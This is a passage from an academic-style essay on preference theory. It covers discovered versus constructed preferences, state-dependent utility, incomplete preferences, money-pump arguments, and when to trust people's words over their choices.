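After failing to get rid of preference reversals, Charles Plott proposed in 1996 that people do have stable preferences but must discover them. On this hypothesis, someone's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive because she hasn't yet worked out what the options would mean for her. With practice, feedback and real consequences, her choices settle on what suits her.

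The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways in which preferences can be incomplete. A person who has not ranked two options may be someone who could rank them in only one way if she thought harder or learned more. Or she may be able to rank them in several ways, with nothing to settle which. Plott's hypothesis requires the gaps in people's preferences to be of the first kind, while Slovic's view implies that many are of the second.

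Markets reduce preference reversals, as Plott would predict. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in an auction whose rules made it best to bid what a bet was worth to them. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without real money. After five rounds, most people's bids agreed with their choices, and the remaining inconsistencies ran about equally in both directions. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu got rid of most reversals by repeatedly exploiting people who made them.

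Markets may create preferences rather than help people discover them. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the last price, even when that price gave no information about what the bet was worth to them. They called this shaping. In 2009 Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer found that auctions could gradually remove the usual preference reversals and then produce reversals in the opposite direction, apparently because people who had paid for long shots and lost became too wary of them. This overshooting shouldn't happen if people are discovering a fixed preference.

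At a sports card show, John List gave 148 people one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Since the collectibles were assigned at random, about half the people should have wanted to swap. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors did. Economists call this tendency to value something more because one owns it the endowment effect. Among professional dealers, about 45 percent swapped. List later found that experienced dealers also readily swapped mugs and chocolate bars, so what they had learned wasn't limited to cards.

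Perhaps people who don't get attached to things are more likely to become dealers. List addressed this possibility in 2011 by giving randomly chosen collectors incentives to trade more, and their endowment effect shrank. This is good evidence that experience matters, though the sample was small. It doesn't show what people learn. Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard forced some participants to trade in practice rounds, and afterwards they showed no endowment effect. They had probably learned that trading was harmless rather than which good they preferred.

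The best evidence against Plott comes from an experiment with an unpleasant noise. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people a sample, then asked one group whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then said how much they would want for listening to it for various lengths of time. People in both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Each person's answers were consistent with one another, but they depended on a starting price that the experimenters had picked. If this is how people value new things, a person could pass a test of consistency, such as the one in the Dutch experiment with 25 budget lines, without having had any preference before the first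 question. But a replication in 2014 found a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant, so I would not rest the whole case on this experiment.

### Sleep and wetlands

The two sides predict much the same thing for a choice like sleep. Slovic limits his claim to options that are "important, complex, and perhaps unfamiliar", such as jobs, houses, surgical treatments and environments. The woman has gone to bed early hundreds of times and felt the result the next morning, so she has had the repetition and feedback that Plott thinks people need. Both would expect her to give about the same answer however a friend words the question, and would attribute most of the difference between Monday and Thursday to how she slept.

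Suppose a survey asks her what she would pay each year to protect a wetland she has never visited. She has never made such a purchase, and she won't find out if she names the wrong amount. Slovic would expect her answer to depend heavily on the question. In an experiment he describes, Julie Irwin and colleagues asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41 percent of respondents chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Plott would also expect her first answer to be unreliable, but he would add that she has a real preference about the wetland that she hasn't had the chance to discover.

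To test Plott's view against Slovic's, researchers could start two groups of residents with different questions, one asking for a choice and the other for a price, and then give both groups several weeks of information, site visits and discussion. It would support Plott if both groups ended up valuing the wetland about equally, and Slovic if each settled on a different value and stuck to it. Agreement would be more convincing if the groups never heard each other's figures, because otherwise they might be copying one another.

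Based on the constructive view, Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic recommend that designers of environmental surveys work as architects, who build a defensible value, rather than as archaeologists, who dig one up. The designers would break the decision into parts, such as wildlife, flood protection and cost, and help respondents weigh and combine them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean sees a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor who explains the options also helps form the patient's preference and has to do so without taking over the decision.

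Making a choice can have a lasting effect on preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper mainly about AI systems that shape what people want, reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A resident who votes for the wetland in a survey may therefore care about it more next year, and a second survey could then measure a preference that the first helped to create.

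## Whether one ranking can take in changing circumstances

If a resident cares more about a wetland after voting to protect it, an economist who believes in one ranking can say that her preferences stayed the same and only her situation changed, because she always cared more about places she had voted to protect than about places she had never thought of. The same explanation works for the woman and her evenings. If her options are "an early night after sleeping badly" and "an early night after sleeping well", rather than just "an early night", she can choose sleep on Monday and exercise on Thursday while following a single ranking.

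### Stable tastes in changing situations

The economists Stigler and Becker made the boldest version of this claim in 1977. They argued that tastes don't change capriciously or differ much between people, and compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains. On their account, people combine goods with time and skill to produce the things they really want. Someone who listens to more and more classical music has become better at listening, so an hour of music now gives her more of an enjoyment she wanted all along, even though her tastes haven't changed.

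This differs from the view that the weights on a person's desires change, though both can give the same values. In the earlier example, an early night always scored 4 for rest, and the weight on rest was 0.7 after a short night and 0.3 after a long one. Stigler and Becker would keep the weight fixed, say at 0.5, and let the score change. An early night would then provide 5.6 units of rest after a short night and 2.4 after a long one. In both versions the early night is worth 2.8 after a short night and 1.2 after a long one, so we can't tell from her choices which version is right.

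Measurements might show whether one ranking can explain her choices. An early night plausibly restores a tired person more than a rested one. But for one ranking to explain her choice about the gym, an hour of exercise would have to do her less than half as much good after a short night, which is harder to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists find it very difficult to work out how people turn goods into what they want, so in practice they often have to assume the answer.

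The view that the weights move is compatible with one ranking too. The value of option x in state s was

U(x, s) = w(s)·v(x),

which is a single function of the option and the state together. It gives a number to each evening after each kind of night, and those four numbers form a complete and transitive ranking. A reversal between Monday and Thursday therefore can't refute the claim that she has one ranking, as long as something differed between the two days.

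### The guest who leaves the last apple

Sometimes the only circumstance that changes is which other options are available. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss an example by the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. She isn't confused about what she wants, but her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she turns down an apple in the first case and takes the same apple in the second, even though she could have taken nothing both times.

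The example comes from Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), which argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's goals, values or norms. A defender of one ranking can reply that the economist described the options badly. The guest ranks taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Her choices are consistent under that description. But the economist had to know about manners to describe the options this way, so the defender keeps the single ranking by accepting much of Sen's point.

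Bossert and Suzumura keep the original descriptions and change the test. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu. The chosen option must be at least as good as every permitted option, but it can be worse than a forbidden one. With one apple in the basket, politeness forbids taking it, so taking nothing reveals no preference between nothing and an apple. With two apples, she may take either, and taking one reveals that she likes it at least as much as nothing, which no longer contradicts her choice from the one-apple basket.

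The method allows any list of forbidden options, which makes it general, but the norms have to be identified from something other than the choices themselves. Otherwise, an economist could explain any choice by saying that a norm forbade every other option.

In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned from the offer that people take cocaine in the house. Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 10 to him, going home 6 and tea in a house where people take cocaine 2, and he initially thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the house is drug-free. Tea is then worth 8.4 on average, so he accepts. After the offer of cocaine, tea is worth 2, so he leaves. He has kept the same ranking of outcomes and changed only his beliefs.

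One ranking fits the apple and tea choices well because we can say what the extra option changed. The microwave oven choices are harder to fit. Adding a large Panasonic at a poor price made a smaller Panasonic more popular, yet it's hard to name anything about owning the smaller oven that had changed. An economist could still list "the small Panasonic, chosen when a larger one was available" as a separate option, but only because people had chosen it more often.

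### How fine the descriptions can get

If the description of an option may include any difference between two occasions, no choices can count as inconsistent. The man who chose a safe bet and then asked a higher price for the long shot ranked "the safe bet when choosing" above "the long shot when choosing", and "the long shot when pricing" above "the safe bet when pricing". This ranking would not help someone who wanted to give him whichever bet he preferred.

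*Objects of revealed preference* raises a related difficulty. A person who takes an apple instead of a banana may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may prefer whatever is on the left. She might also care that it is Monday afternoon in Paris. If an economist includes all of these details in the description of each option, no option appears in two different choices, so he can't combine her choices into a ranking. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they end up with. This makes the ranking testable, but it misrepresents anyone who takes the apple to leave the banana for a friend.

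The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the chance to climb. These preferences form a circle, which disappears if we treat staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains as separate options. Staying at home then goes at the top of his ranking if he turned down Rome, and at the bottom if he turned down the mountains.

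Broome thought we should treat two outcomes as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might be a good enough reason for such a preference. By the same rule, an evening at the gym when tired can count as a different outcome from one when rested, but a bet is the same outcome whether someone is asked to price it or to choose between it and another bet.

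The rule gives consistency some content, but it raises a problem for the view, held by many economists and philosophers following David Hume, that reason can't criticise what people want and can only require their preferences to fit together. Broome argued that this view is unstable, because whether preferences fit together depends on which differences it is rational to care about. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that the argument has some force but doesn't defeat the Humean position. A Humean could, for example, accept any difference that Maurice cares about. But it is hard to find out whether he cares about the difference between the two ways of staying at home, because he can never choose between them. One is available only when the alternative is Rome, and the other only when it is the mountains.

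An economist who wants to predict choices can avoid the argument about reason by accepting a description of the circumstances only if it predicts new choices. A researcher should apply the same test to a new component of desire. "After sleeping badly" passes if it predicts what the woman does after next month's bad nights. "On a Monday in Paris" probably wouldn't predict her later choices.

### Comparing a tired evening with a rested one

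The woman's case raises the same difficulty as Maurice's. On Monday evening she can choose between an early night and the gym, but she can't choose whether to be tired or rested, so her choices only compare options within the same state.

The mathematics makes this precise. Let f(s) be any number that depends only on the state, and add it to the value of every option in that state. If an early night was better than the gym,

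U(early night, s) > U(gym, s),

then it still is, because f(s) appears on both sides:

U(early night, s) + f(s) > U(gym, s) + f(s).

Suppose f is 0 after a short night and 2 after a long one.

| Evening | Original value | With f(s) added |
|---|---|---|
| Early night after a short night | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Gym after a short night | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Early night after a long night | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Gym after a long night | 2.1 | 4.1 |

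Both columns predict that she will go to bed early after a short night's sleep and go to the gym after a long one. But her best evening follows a short night's sleep in the original column and a long one in the other. The original numbers came from weights and scores that only had to fit her choices, so they aren't evidence that she likes getting little sleep.

Economists call U(x, s) a state-dependent utility function. They use such functions to study insurance, for example, because £1,000 may be worth either more or less to people when they are ill than when they are well.

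Letting her bet on the state doesn't help. Suppose that on Sunday she has an even chance of a short or a long night, and she decides in advance how to spend the next evening in each case. Going to bed early after a short night and going to the gym after a long one is worth 2.45 on average, while going to the gym in both cases is worth 1.5. Adding f(s) raises the average value of both plans by 1, so she still chooses the first.

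Bets add another ambiguity. If she prefers a ticket that pays £10 after a long night to one that pays £10 after a short night, she may think a long night is more likely, or she may value £10 more when she is rested. Either would have the same effect on the bets she accepts.

A choice that affects which state she will be in does help. Suppose earplugs would raise her chance of a long night from 50 to 80 percent. With the original numbers, they lower the average value of her Monday evening from 2.45 to 2.24, so she shouldn't use them even if they are free. With f(s) added, they raise it from 3.45 to 3.84. If she pays for earplugs, an observer who knows how they change the odds has some evidence about how she compares the two states, although she may just dislike lying awake.

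A person's current state can also affect planning choices like this. The office workers in Amsterdam were influenced by their hunger when they chose a snack for the following week, and a woman who buys earplugs after three bad nights may be overestimating how much she will value sleep next month. The alternative is to ask her whether she would rather be rested and at the gym or tired and in bed. She could answer easily, but her answer would be a stated preference with nothing at stake. So a single ranking that covers both Monday and Thursday requires more than a record of what she did on those evenings.

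### When nothing fixes the weights

So far, every state has come with exact weights. If the woman's week determines how much company and quiet count this evening, a vector of desires and a utility function that depends on the state are equivalent. If nothing determines the weights, neither her circumstances nor anything she would discover by thinking about it, her preferences are incomplete and the two are no longer equivalent.

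The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among such cases choices that a person may have no way to resolve. For example, someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Such choices are often between things that philosophers call incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure both. People can still rank some incommensurable things. Most would rather miss a concert than lose a friend, even though they have no unit for measuring both music and friendship.

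A person who can't rank two options looks indifferent to an observer, since in both cases the person may just pick one. Philosophers distinguish the two with the small-improvement test. Suppose the woman can't decide between dinner with friends and a quiet evening at home. A friend then offers to drive her home after dinner, which makes dinner slightly better. If she had been indifferent, she should now prefer dinner, because an improved dinner is better than anything exactly as good as the original dinner. So if she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent between the original options.

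The test can mislead because she may fail to notice a very small improvement, as with the thousand cups of coffee. The improvement therefore has to be one that she plainly prefers when comparing the two dinners directly. She might also have a definite preference that she hasn't worked out yet. An hour's thought might then settle her choice, although the offer of a lift home wouldn't.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences like hers. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher utility. Suppose two weightings of company and quiet both seem reasonable to her this evening, and she has no reason to favour either. Dinner scores 4 for company and 1 for quiet, as before, and the lift raises its quiet score to 1.2.

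| Option (company, quiet) | Weights 0.6, 0.4 | Weights 0.4, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner (4, 1) | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| Dinner with a lift home (4, 1.2) | 2.88 | 2.32 |
| Evening at home (0, 4) | 1.60 | 2.40 |

Dinner with a lift scores higher than plain dinner in both columns, so she prefers it. Each dinner scores higher than the evening at home in one column and lower in the other, so she has no preference between home and either dinner. No single column of numbers could represent this pattern. A larger improvement would make her prefer dinner to home, since dinner scores higher under both weightings once its score for quiet exceeds about 1.33. Adding every weighting between these two would not change her preferences, because whatever is better under both is also better under any mixture of them.

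Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a large class of incomplete preferences works this way. Their theorem covers preferences over gambles and keeps the usual assumptions of expected utility theory except completeness. Preferences must be transitive, they must not jump when probabilities change slightly, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change how they compare. Then there is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If a single function is enough, the preferences are complete and the result is ordinary expected utility.

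Beliefs can produce the same kind of gap. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who can't choose an insurance policy. She may not know how much risk she is willing to bear, so her tastes are imprecise and a model of her choices needs several utility functions. Or she may not know how likely she is to fall ill, so the model needs several probabilities.

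### Experiments that let people avoid choosing

Most experiments require people to choose, which hides incomplete preferences. In their working paper *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) let participants avoid choosing. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Urn A held 100 balls in a known mixture, which went from all red to all black over 21 decisions, five balls at a time. Urn B held 100 balls in a mixture that nobody in the room knew. For each decision, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent and have a fair random device pick for them.

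A participant with a single estimate of her chances in urn B should be indifferent at most once, when urn A offers exactly the same chance. Someone who thinks the chance could be anything from 40 to 60 percent may be unable to rank the urns when A offers 45, 50 or 55 percent, so she may use the middle option three times. About half the participants used it more than once. Hardly anyone did when the researchers replaced urn B with a guaranteed payment, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

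But some people with complete preferences may like leaving a choice to chance, especially if they can mix a known risk with an unknown one. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate the two explanations. About half of the people who had shown the unusual pattern behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they liked randomising. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. So roughly a quarter of all participants showed clear signs of incomplete preferences, about half the share the working paper had suggested.

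Nielsen and Rigotti let people say directly that they didn't know how they ranked two options. They asked 639 Americans to compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, was a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In each of 50 comparisons, a participant could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them. An algorithm used her rankings to estimate which of two other gambles she would choose, and the researchers paid her accordingly. The algorithm didn't use the comparisons she said she couldn't make, so she had a reason to say she didn't know instead of guessing.

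Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but this was the answer in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. When the researchers ran the experiment with new participants and told them the exact probability, 37 percent still said at least once that they didn't know. The researchers conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from imprecise tastes rather than uncertainty about the dictionary.

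People seem to have used "I don't know" to mean something different from "the same". When comparing a gamble with itself, 93 percent answered "the same". People mostly answered "I don't know" when two gambles were far apart, with one paying much more for a verb and the other much more for anything else. "The same" was a more common answer for similar gambles.

Another check uses the rule that a participant who can't rank gamble A against gamble B shouldn't prefer B to a gamble that pays more than A in both cases. About 87 percent of the relevant preferences followed this rule, as did 89 percent when participants had called A and B equal. The check suggests that people answered sensibly but, unlike a true small-improvement test, it can't distinguish incompleteness from indifference.

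Nielsen and Rigotti also made the same people choose between the same gambles without letting them say they didn't know. People then contradicted 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated elsewhere in the experiment, and 4.0 percent of their choices broke transitivity, compared with 1.7 percent of their strict preferences when they could decline to rank. If every contradiction reflects hidden incompleteness, 98 percent of participants had incomplete preferences. The comparisons that produced the most contradictions were also the ones that other people most often said they couldn't make, which supports this reading. But someone with a complete ranking would also make most of her mistakes on hard comparisons, and the researchers accept that their data can't rule out random variation in choice, so the 98 percent figure is better treated as an upper limit.

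When gambles included unknown amounts of money or deliberately awkward sums, 76 percent of a new group said at least once that they didn't know. Those participants may have known what they wanted but not what was on offer, so they are a less useful comparison for the woman, who knows what dinner with her friends is like.

Experiments without gambles are closer to her situation. In one that Nielsen and Rigotti describe, people chose between headsets, and 35 percent paid a small cost to put off the decision at least once. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that most people who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by hesitating, rather than by making inconsistent choices. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of them better than one with a complete ranking. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021),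 people could select several options from each menu. Models with stable preferences that allowed for ties, gaps or both fitted nearly 60 percent of participants well.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found that even flexible models with complete preferences often couldn't explain people's choices under uncertainty. They attribute deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. Together, the experiments make it likely that many people have some gaps in their preferences, though these gaps are small in simple choices about money.

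### Selling ornament boxes in a circle

The harm usually attributed to gaps or circles in people's preferences is the money pump that caught the stamp collector. The chooser with the three boxes of Christmas ornaments is also vulnerable to it, because she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. If she starts with box 1, a dealer can charge her ten cents a time to swap it for box 3, then box 3 for box 2, then box 2 for box 1.

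She can protect herself by looking ahead. Suppose she knows that the dealer will offer these three swaps in order and leave as soon as she refuses one. If she accepted box 2, she would then pay to swap it for box 1. So when she holds box 3, her choice is between keeping it and ending up with box 1, and she prefers box 3. She therefore makes the first swap, refuses the second and goes home with a box she likes better than the one she started with, having paid ten cents.

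A cleverer dealer can exploit her foresight, using a money pump that Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described in 2020. The chooser again holds box 1. The dealer makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She pays ten cents and keeps box 1 | She will take box 2 |
| 2 | She swaps box 1 for box 2 | She will take box 3 |
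| 3 | She swaps box 1 for box 3 | She keeps box 1 |

She reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take box 3, which she prefers to box 1. At the second she would therefore take box 2, to avoid ending up with box 3. So at the first offer she chooses between paying ten cents to keep box 1 and ending up with box 2, and she pays. But she could have kept box 1 for nothing by refusing all three offers.

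She could still escape by resolving to refuse every offer and sticking to it. She would then have to turn down box 3 at the last offer, even though she prefers it to the box in her hand. The argument is strongest against someone who always acts on her current preference. Also, few dealers know their customers' preferences this well.

The woman's choices change from evening to evening without being circular, because she ranks the gym differently in different states. But she can still lose money. Suppose she has a place in Saturday's gym class. On Monday she is tired and pays £2 to switch to Saturday's yoga class, which is more restful. By Thursday she has slept well and pays £2 to switch back. She has spent £4 to end up in the class she started with, yet her choices fit a single ranking perfectly if an economist describes each class along with how she felt when she chose it.

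She would have kept her money if she had ranked Saturday's classes by how tired she expected to be on Saturday. So it matters which circumstances the description includes. How tired she will be when she does something is usually a good reason to want it more or less, but her tiredness when she books a class is a reason only if it helps her predict how tired she will be on Saturday.

### Trading without a ranking

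Incomplete preferences face a different argument, because they need not contain a cycle that can be exploited. The woman in the earlier example prefers dinner with a lift to dinner without one, but can't rank either against an evening at home. Suppose she plans to have dinner with a lift tonight. A friend suggests staying at home instead, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer dinner. Another friend then suggests dinner without a lift, and she agrees again, since she doesn't prefer staying at home. She ends up with something worse than her original plan, without ever acting against a preference.

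The woman's preferences allowed her to make both swaps, but she could have refused either one. The person with circular preferences over boxes wanted each trade. The argument against the woman therefore needs a further premise, that rational preferences shouldn't even permit such a loss.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth suggested a way for her to avoid it. He imagined an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function. The committee makes a change only if at least one member gains and none loses. If the two weightings in the table are the members, the committee would refuse to swap dinner with a lift for an evening at home, because the member who cares more about company would object. It would also refuse the reverse swap. Such an agent can't be led step by step to something worse, because no trade lowers either utility. But it tends to keep whatever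 it has. Economists have used incomplete preferences to explain the same tendency in people, though a dislike of losses would also explain it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defended incomplete preferences with a looser rule in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He disputed the claim that any sufficiently capable AI system must maximise expected utility or else choose strategies that leave it worse off. He argued that the theorems cited for this claim mostly assume complete preferences and don't prove that an agent with incomplete ones will lose anything. Such an agent can avoid losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the woman may give up dinner with a lift for an evening at home, but she must then refuse dinner without a lift.

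Critics such as Gustafsson object that this makes her choice depend on the past. Two women with the same evenings open to them may both be planning to stay at home when a friend suggests dinner without a lift. One may accept, but the other must refuse because she turned down a lift earlier. If only future consequences should matter, this looks irrational. The objection seems weaker for people than for idealised agents, since people often let what they have turned down affect what they do next, and the defenders of one ranking were willing to count what Maurice had turned down as part of his options.

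Wentworth later found a problem with his committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that its members would do better to agree in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose the woman expects one invitation next weekend, equally likely to be to a party or a silent retreat. The party would add 3 to the utility function that favours company and take 1 from the one that favours quiet. The retreat would do the reverse. Here are the average results of each plan.

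| Plan | Function favouring company | Function favouring quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either invitation | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the party | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the retreat | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either invitation | 1 | 1 |

A committee whose members can veto would refuse both invitations, since each harms one member. But both members would do better on average if the committee accepted whichever invitation came. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them.

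The example supports part of that conclusion. If she can plan ahead and keep to the plan, she shouldn't refuse both invitations. But the two functions still rank accepting either invitation and accepting only the party in opposite orders, so her preferences don't determine which of the three remaining plans she should choose. If she accepts either invitation, her behaviour fits a single utility function that gives one of the two anything from a third to three times as much weight as the other. If she accepts only the party, it fits one that gives the function favouring company at least three times as much weight. An observer could fit a single ranking to whichever plan she adopted, although she had no such ranking beforehand.

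## Which to believe when words and choices conflict

Suppose a woman tells a friend on Sunday that she wants to go to the gym on Monday, but goes to bed early that day instead. Whether the friend should believe her words or her choice depends on why they conflict, and there are at least four possible reasons.

A person's words and choices may conflict because she made a mistake. If she said she wanted to go to the gym but went to bed because she thought it was closed, her friend should go by what she said. What she says can also be mistaken. Someone who has never tried spinning may say she would love it, then find five minutes into a class that she doesn't. In both cases the remedy is to correct the mistake and see what she does next.

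She may have lacked self-control, staying in bed even though she knew the gym was open and still thought she should go. The remedy is to let her commit in advance, for example by giving her friend £20 to keep if she doesn't turn up.

She may have said what her friend wanted to hear, especially if he goes to the gym himself. In that case, her choice is better evidence of what she wants than her answer is. If he wants an honest answer, he should have someone else ask her, or ask a question where she will lose something if her answer is untrue.

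Finally, her circumstances may have changed. If she slept only four hours on Sunday night, she may have been right on Sunday about what she would want after a normal night's sleep, and still have wanted something else when she was tired on Monday. Her friend can believe both her words and her choice, and should ask separately about tired evenings in future.

Weak self-control and changed circumstances are hard to tell apart, because in both cases she would rather be in bed on Monday evening. It helps to ask what she would have said on Sunday if she had known how badly she would sleep. If she would have planned an early night, her circumstances explain the change. If she would still have planned to go to the gym, and would have handed over the £20, weak self-control is more likely. Even this isn't conclusive, because a rested person may underestimate how tired she will feel, much as the office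 workers in Amsterdam underestimated their hunger.

### When choices mislead

Economists who advise governments usually assume that people's choices show what is good for them. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They think the two are most likely to differ when people accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience of it, are the target of marketing, or weigh the present against the future.

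When new employees at four American companies had to sign up for the retirement savings plan, 25 to 43 percent had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, 86 to 96 percent were in the plan after six months. An economist who inferred preferences from these choices would have to conclude that a change in the enrollment procedure had made most employees want to save.

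Employees' own statements help to explain this. In a survey at one company, two-thirds said they were saving too little. A third of those said they would increase their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues think economists should hesitate to take the choices at face value, though they don't conclude that the employees' words were right. One alternative is to remove the default and make every employee say yes or no by a deadline. Enrolment under this system was between the levels under the other two, but closer to the level under automatic enrolment.

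Another approach is to give more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay about five times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years, and paying a fee lowers the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. New customers probably pay these fees because they haven't yet learned to avoid them, not because they value being able to pay late, so their later behaviour is a better guide to what they want. This approach works only when people get feedback, so it helps less with pensions, since most people retire only once.

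Economists have traditionally ignored what people say about their own behaviour because people can say things without consequence. Beshears and colleagues reply that people also choose things to make an impression, and that what they say can help to predict what they will do. They cite a survey in which 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit. The smokers may have said so to please the interviewer, but 41 percent had also stopped for at least a day during the past year while trying to quit. I find the attempts more persuasive than the answers, because a day without cigarettes is unpleasant and smokers are unlikely to go through it just to impress an interviewer.

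Sometimes the conflict is between two choices. If the woman gives extra weight to the present, like the office workers who swapped their fruit for chocolate, she might commit on Sunday to Monday's gym class but stay at home if she could decide on Monday evening. An economist who trusts only choices has to decide which of these to trust, and Beshears and colleagues accept that this requires a further assumption about what is good for her.

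### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that requires fewer assumptions. They rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions, these rankings contain no cycles, and the rule never overrides a choice the person makes consistently.

Suppose the woman can go to the gym on Monday evening, have an early night, or watch television until midnight. She picks the gym if she decides on Sunday and the early night if she decides on Monday evening. She never picks television when either of the others is available, so the rule ranks both above television. It doesn't rank the gym against the early night, because she chooses each at some point when the other is available.

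Bernheim and Rangel let economists discard suspect choices, such as those of people who misunderstood their options, before applying the rule. If the woman went to bed on Monday because she thought the gym was closed, an economist can drop that choice, and the rule then ranks the gym above the early night. Discarding choices can only add comparisons, because it removes exceptions.

This works well for mistakes because there is a fact about whether the gym was open. It works less well for self-control, because the woman understood her options on both days. The economist could discard Monday's choice as impulsive and conclude that she prefers the gym, or discard Sunday's because she had forgotten what tiredness feels like and conclude that she prefers the early night. He still has to decide which choice to trust, and that was the original question.

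### Whether there is a true preference to find

Many behavioural economists hope to find a person's true preference, what she would choose if she made no errors and had perfect self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that there may be no such thing. DesRoches, in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, discusses their example of Joe, who is choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria.

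Daniel Hausman suggested that if Joe cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he truly prefers the fruit. Infante and his co-authors add that Joe also thinks small pleasures matter and that life has room for spontaneity as well as resolve. He judges that today is a day for cake when the cake is in front of him, and regrets it later when he looks in the mirror. An economist who claims that Joe truly preferred the fruit would have to show that he reasoned badly in the cafeteria, and paying attention to a cake isn't an error of reasoning. The economist is assuming that Joe contains an "inner rational agent" who would weigh health against pleasure in the same way wherever he was.

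This is a strong objection if a person's desires have weights that depend on context. Removing the context then doesn't uncover the correct weights, because a person always pays attention to some things more than others. The objection applies much less to correcting plain mistakes. If Joe wrongly thought the cake was sugar-free, we can correct him without a theory of his true self.

DesRoches answers that some people have commitments that settle the matter. If Joe values his health, stays committed to it in different situations and approves of this commitment on reflection, the commitment gives him a reason to stick to a healthy plan when he sees the cake. A less resolute Joe who foresees the temptation might drink a litre of water beforehand to reduce his craving. He would also choose the fruit, but his stomach would be uncomfortable, so DesRoches thinks he does better simply to keep to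 his plan. This seems right for people who have such a commitment, and DesRoches doesn't claim it covers every choice. But it doesn't help the Joe whom Infante and his co-authors describe if he is as committed to spontaneity as to his health.

Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, raises a different problem. Even if economists could work out what a perfectly rational version of someone would prefer, that version might have different interests from the actual person. The actual person could then get what the rational version wanted and be indifferent to it.

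Fanciullo also argues that "preference" has two meanings. He uses Hausman's example of Jill, who drinks water with dinner because she promised her husband that she would stay sober. She can truthfully say that she would prefer wine, meaning that wine attracts her more, and also that she prefers to drink water, meaning that she ranks water higher once she counts her promise. She has done what she meant to do, though an observer who heard her say she would prefer wine and then saw her drink water might think she was confused or weak-willed. So it helps to check what a person meant before looking for the cause of a conflict.

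### Two selves and one feed

Social media companies mostly infer what users want from what they look at. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

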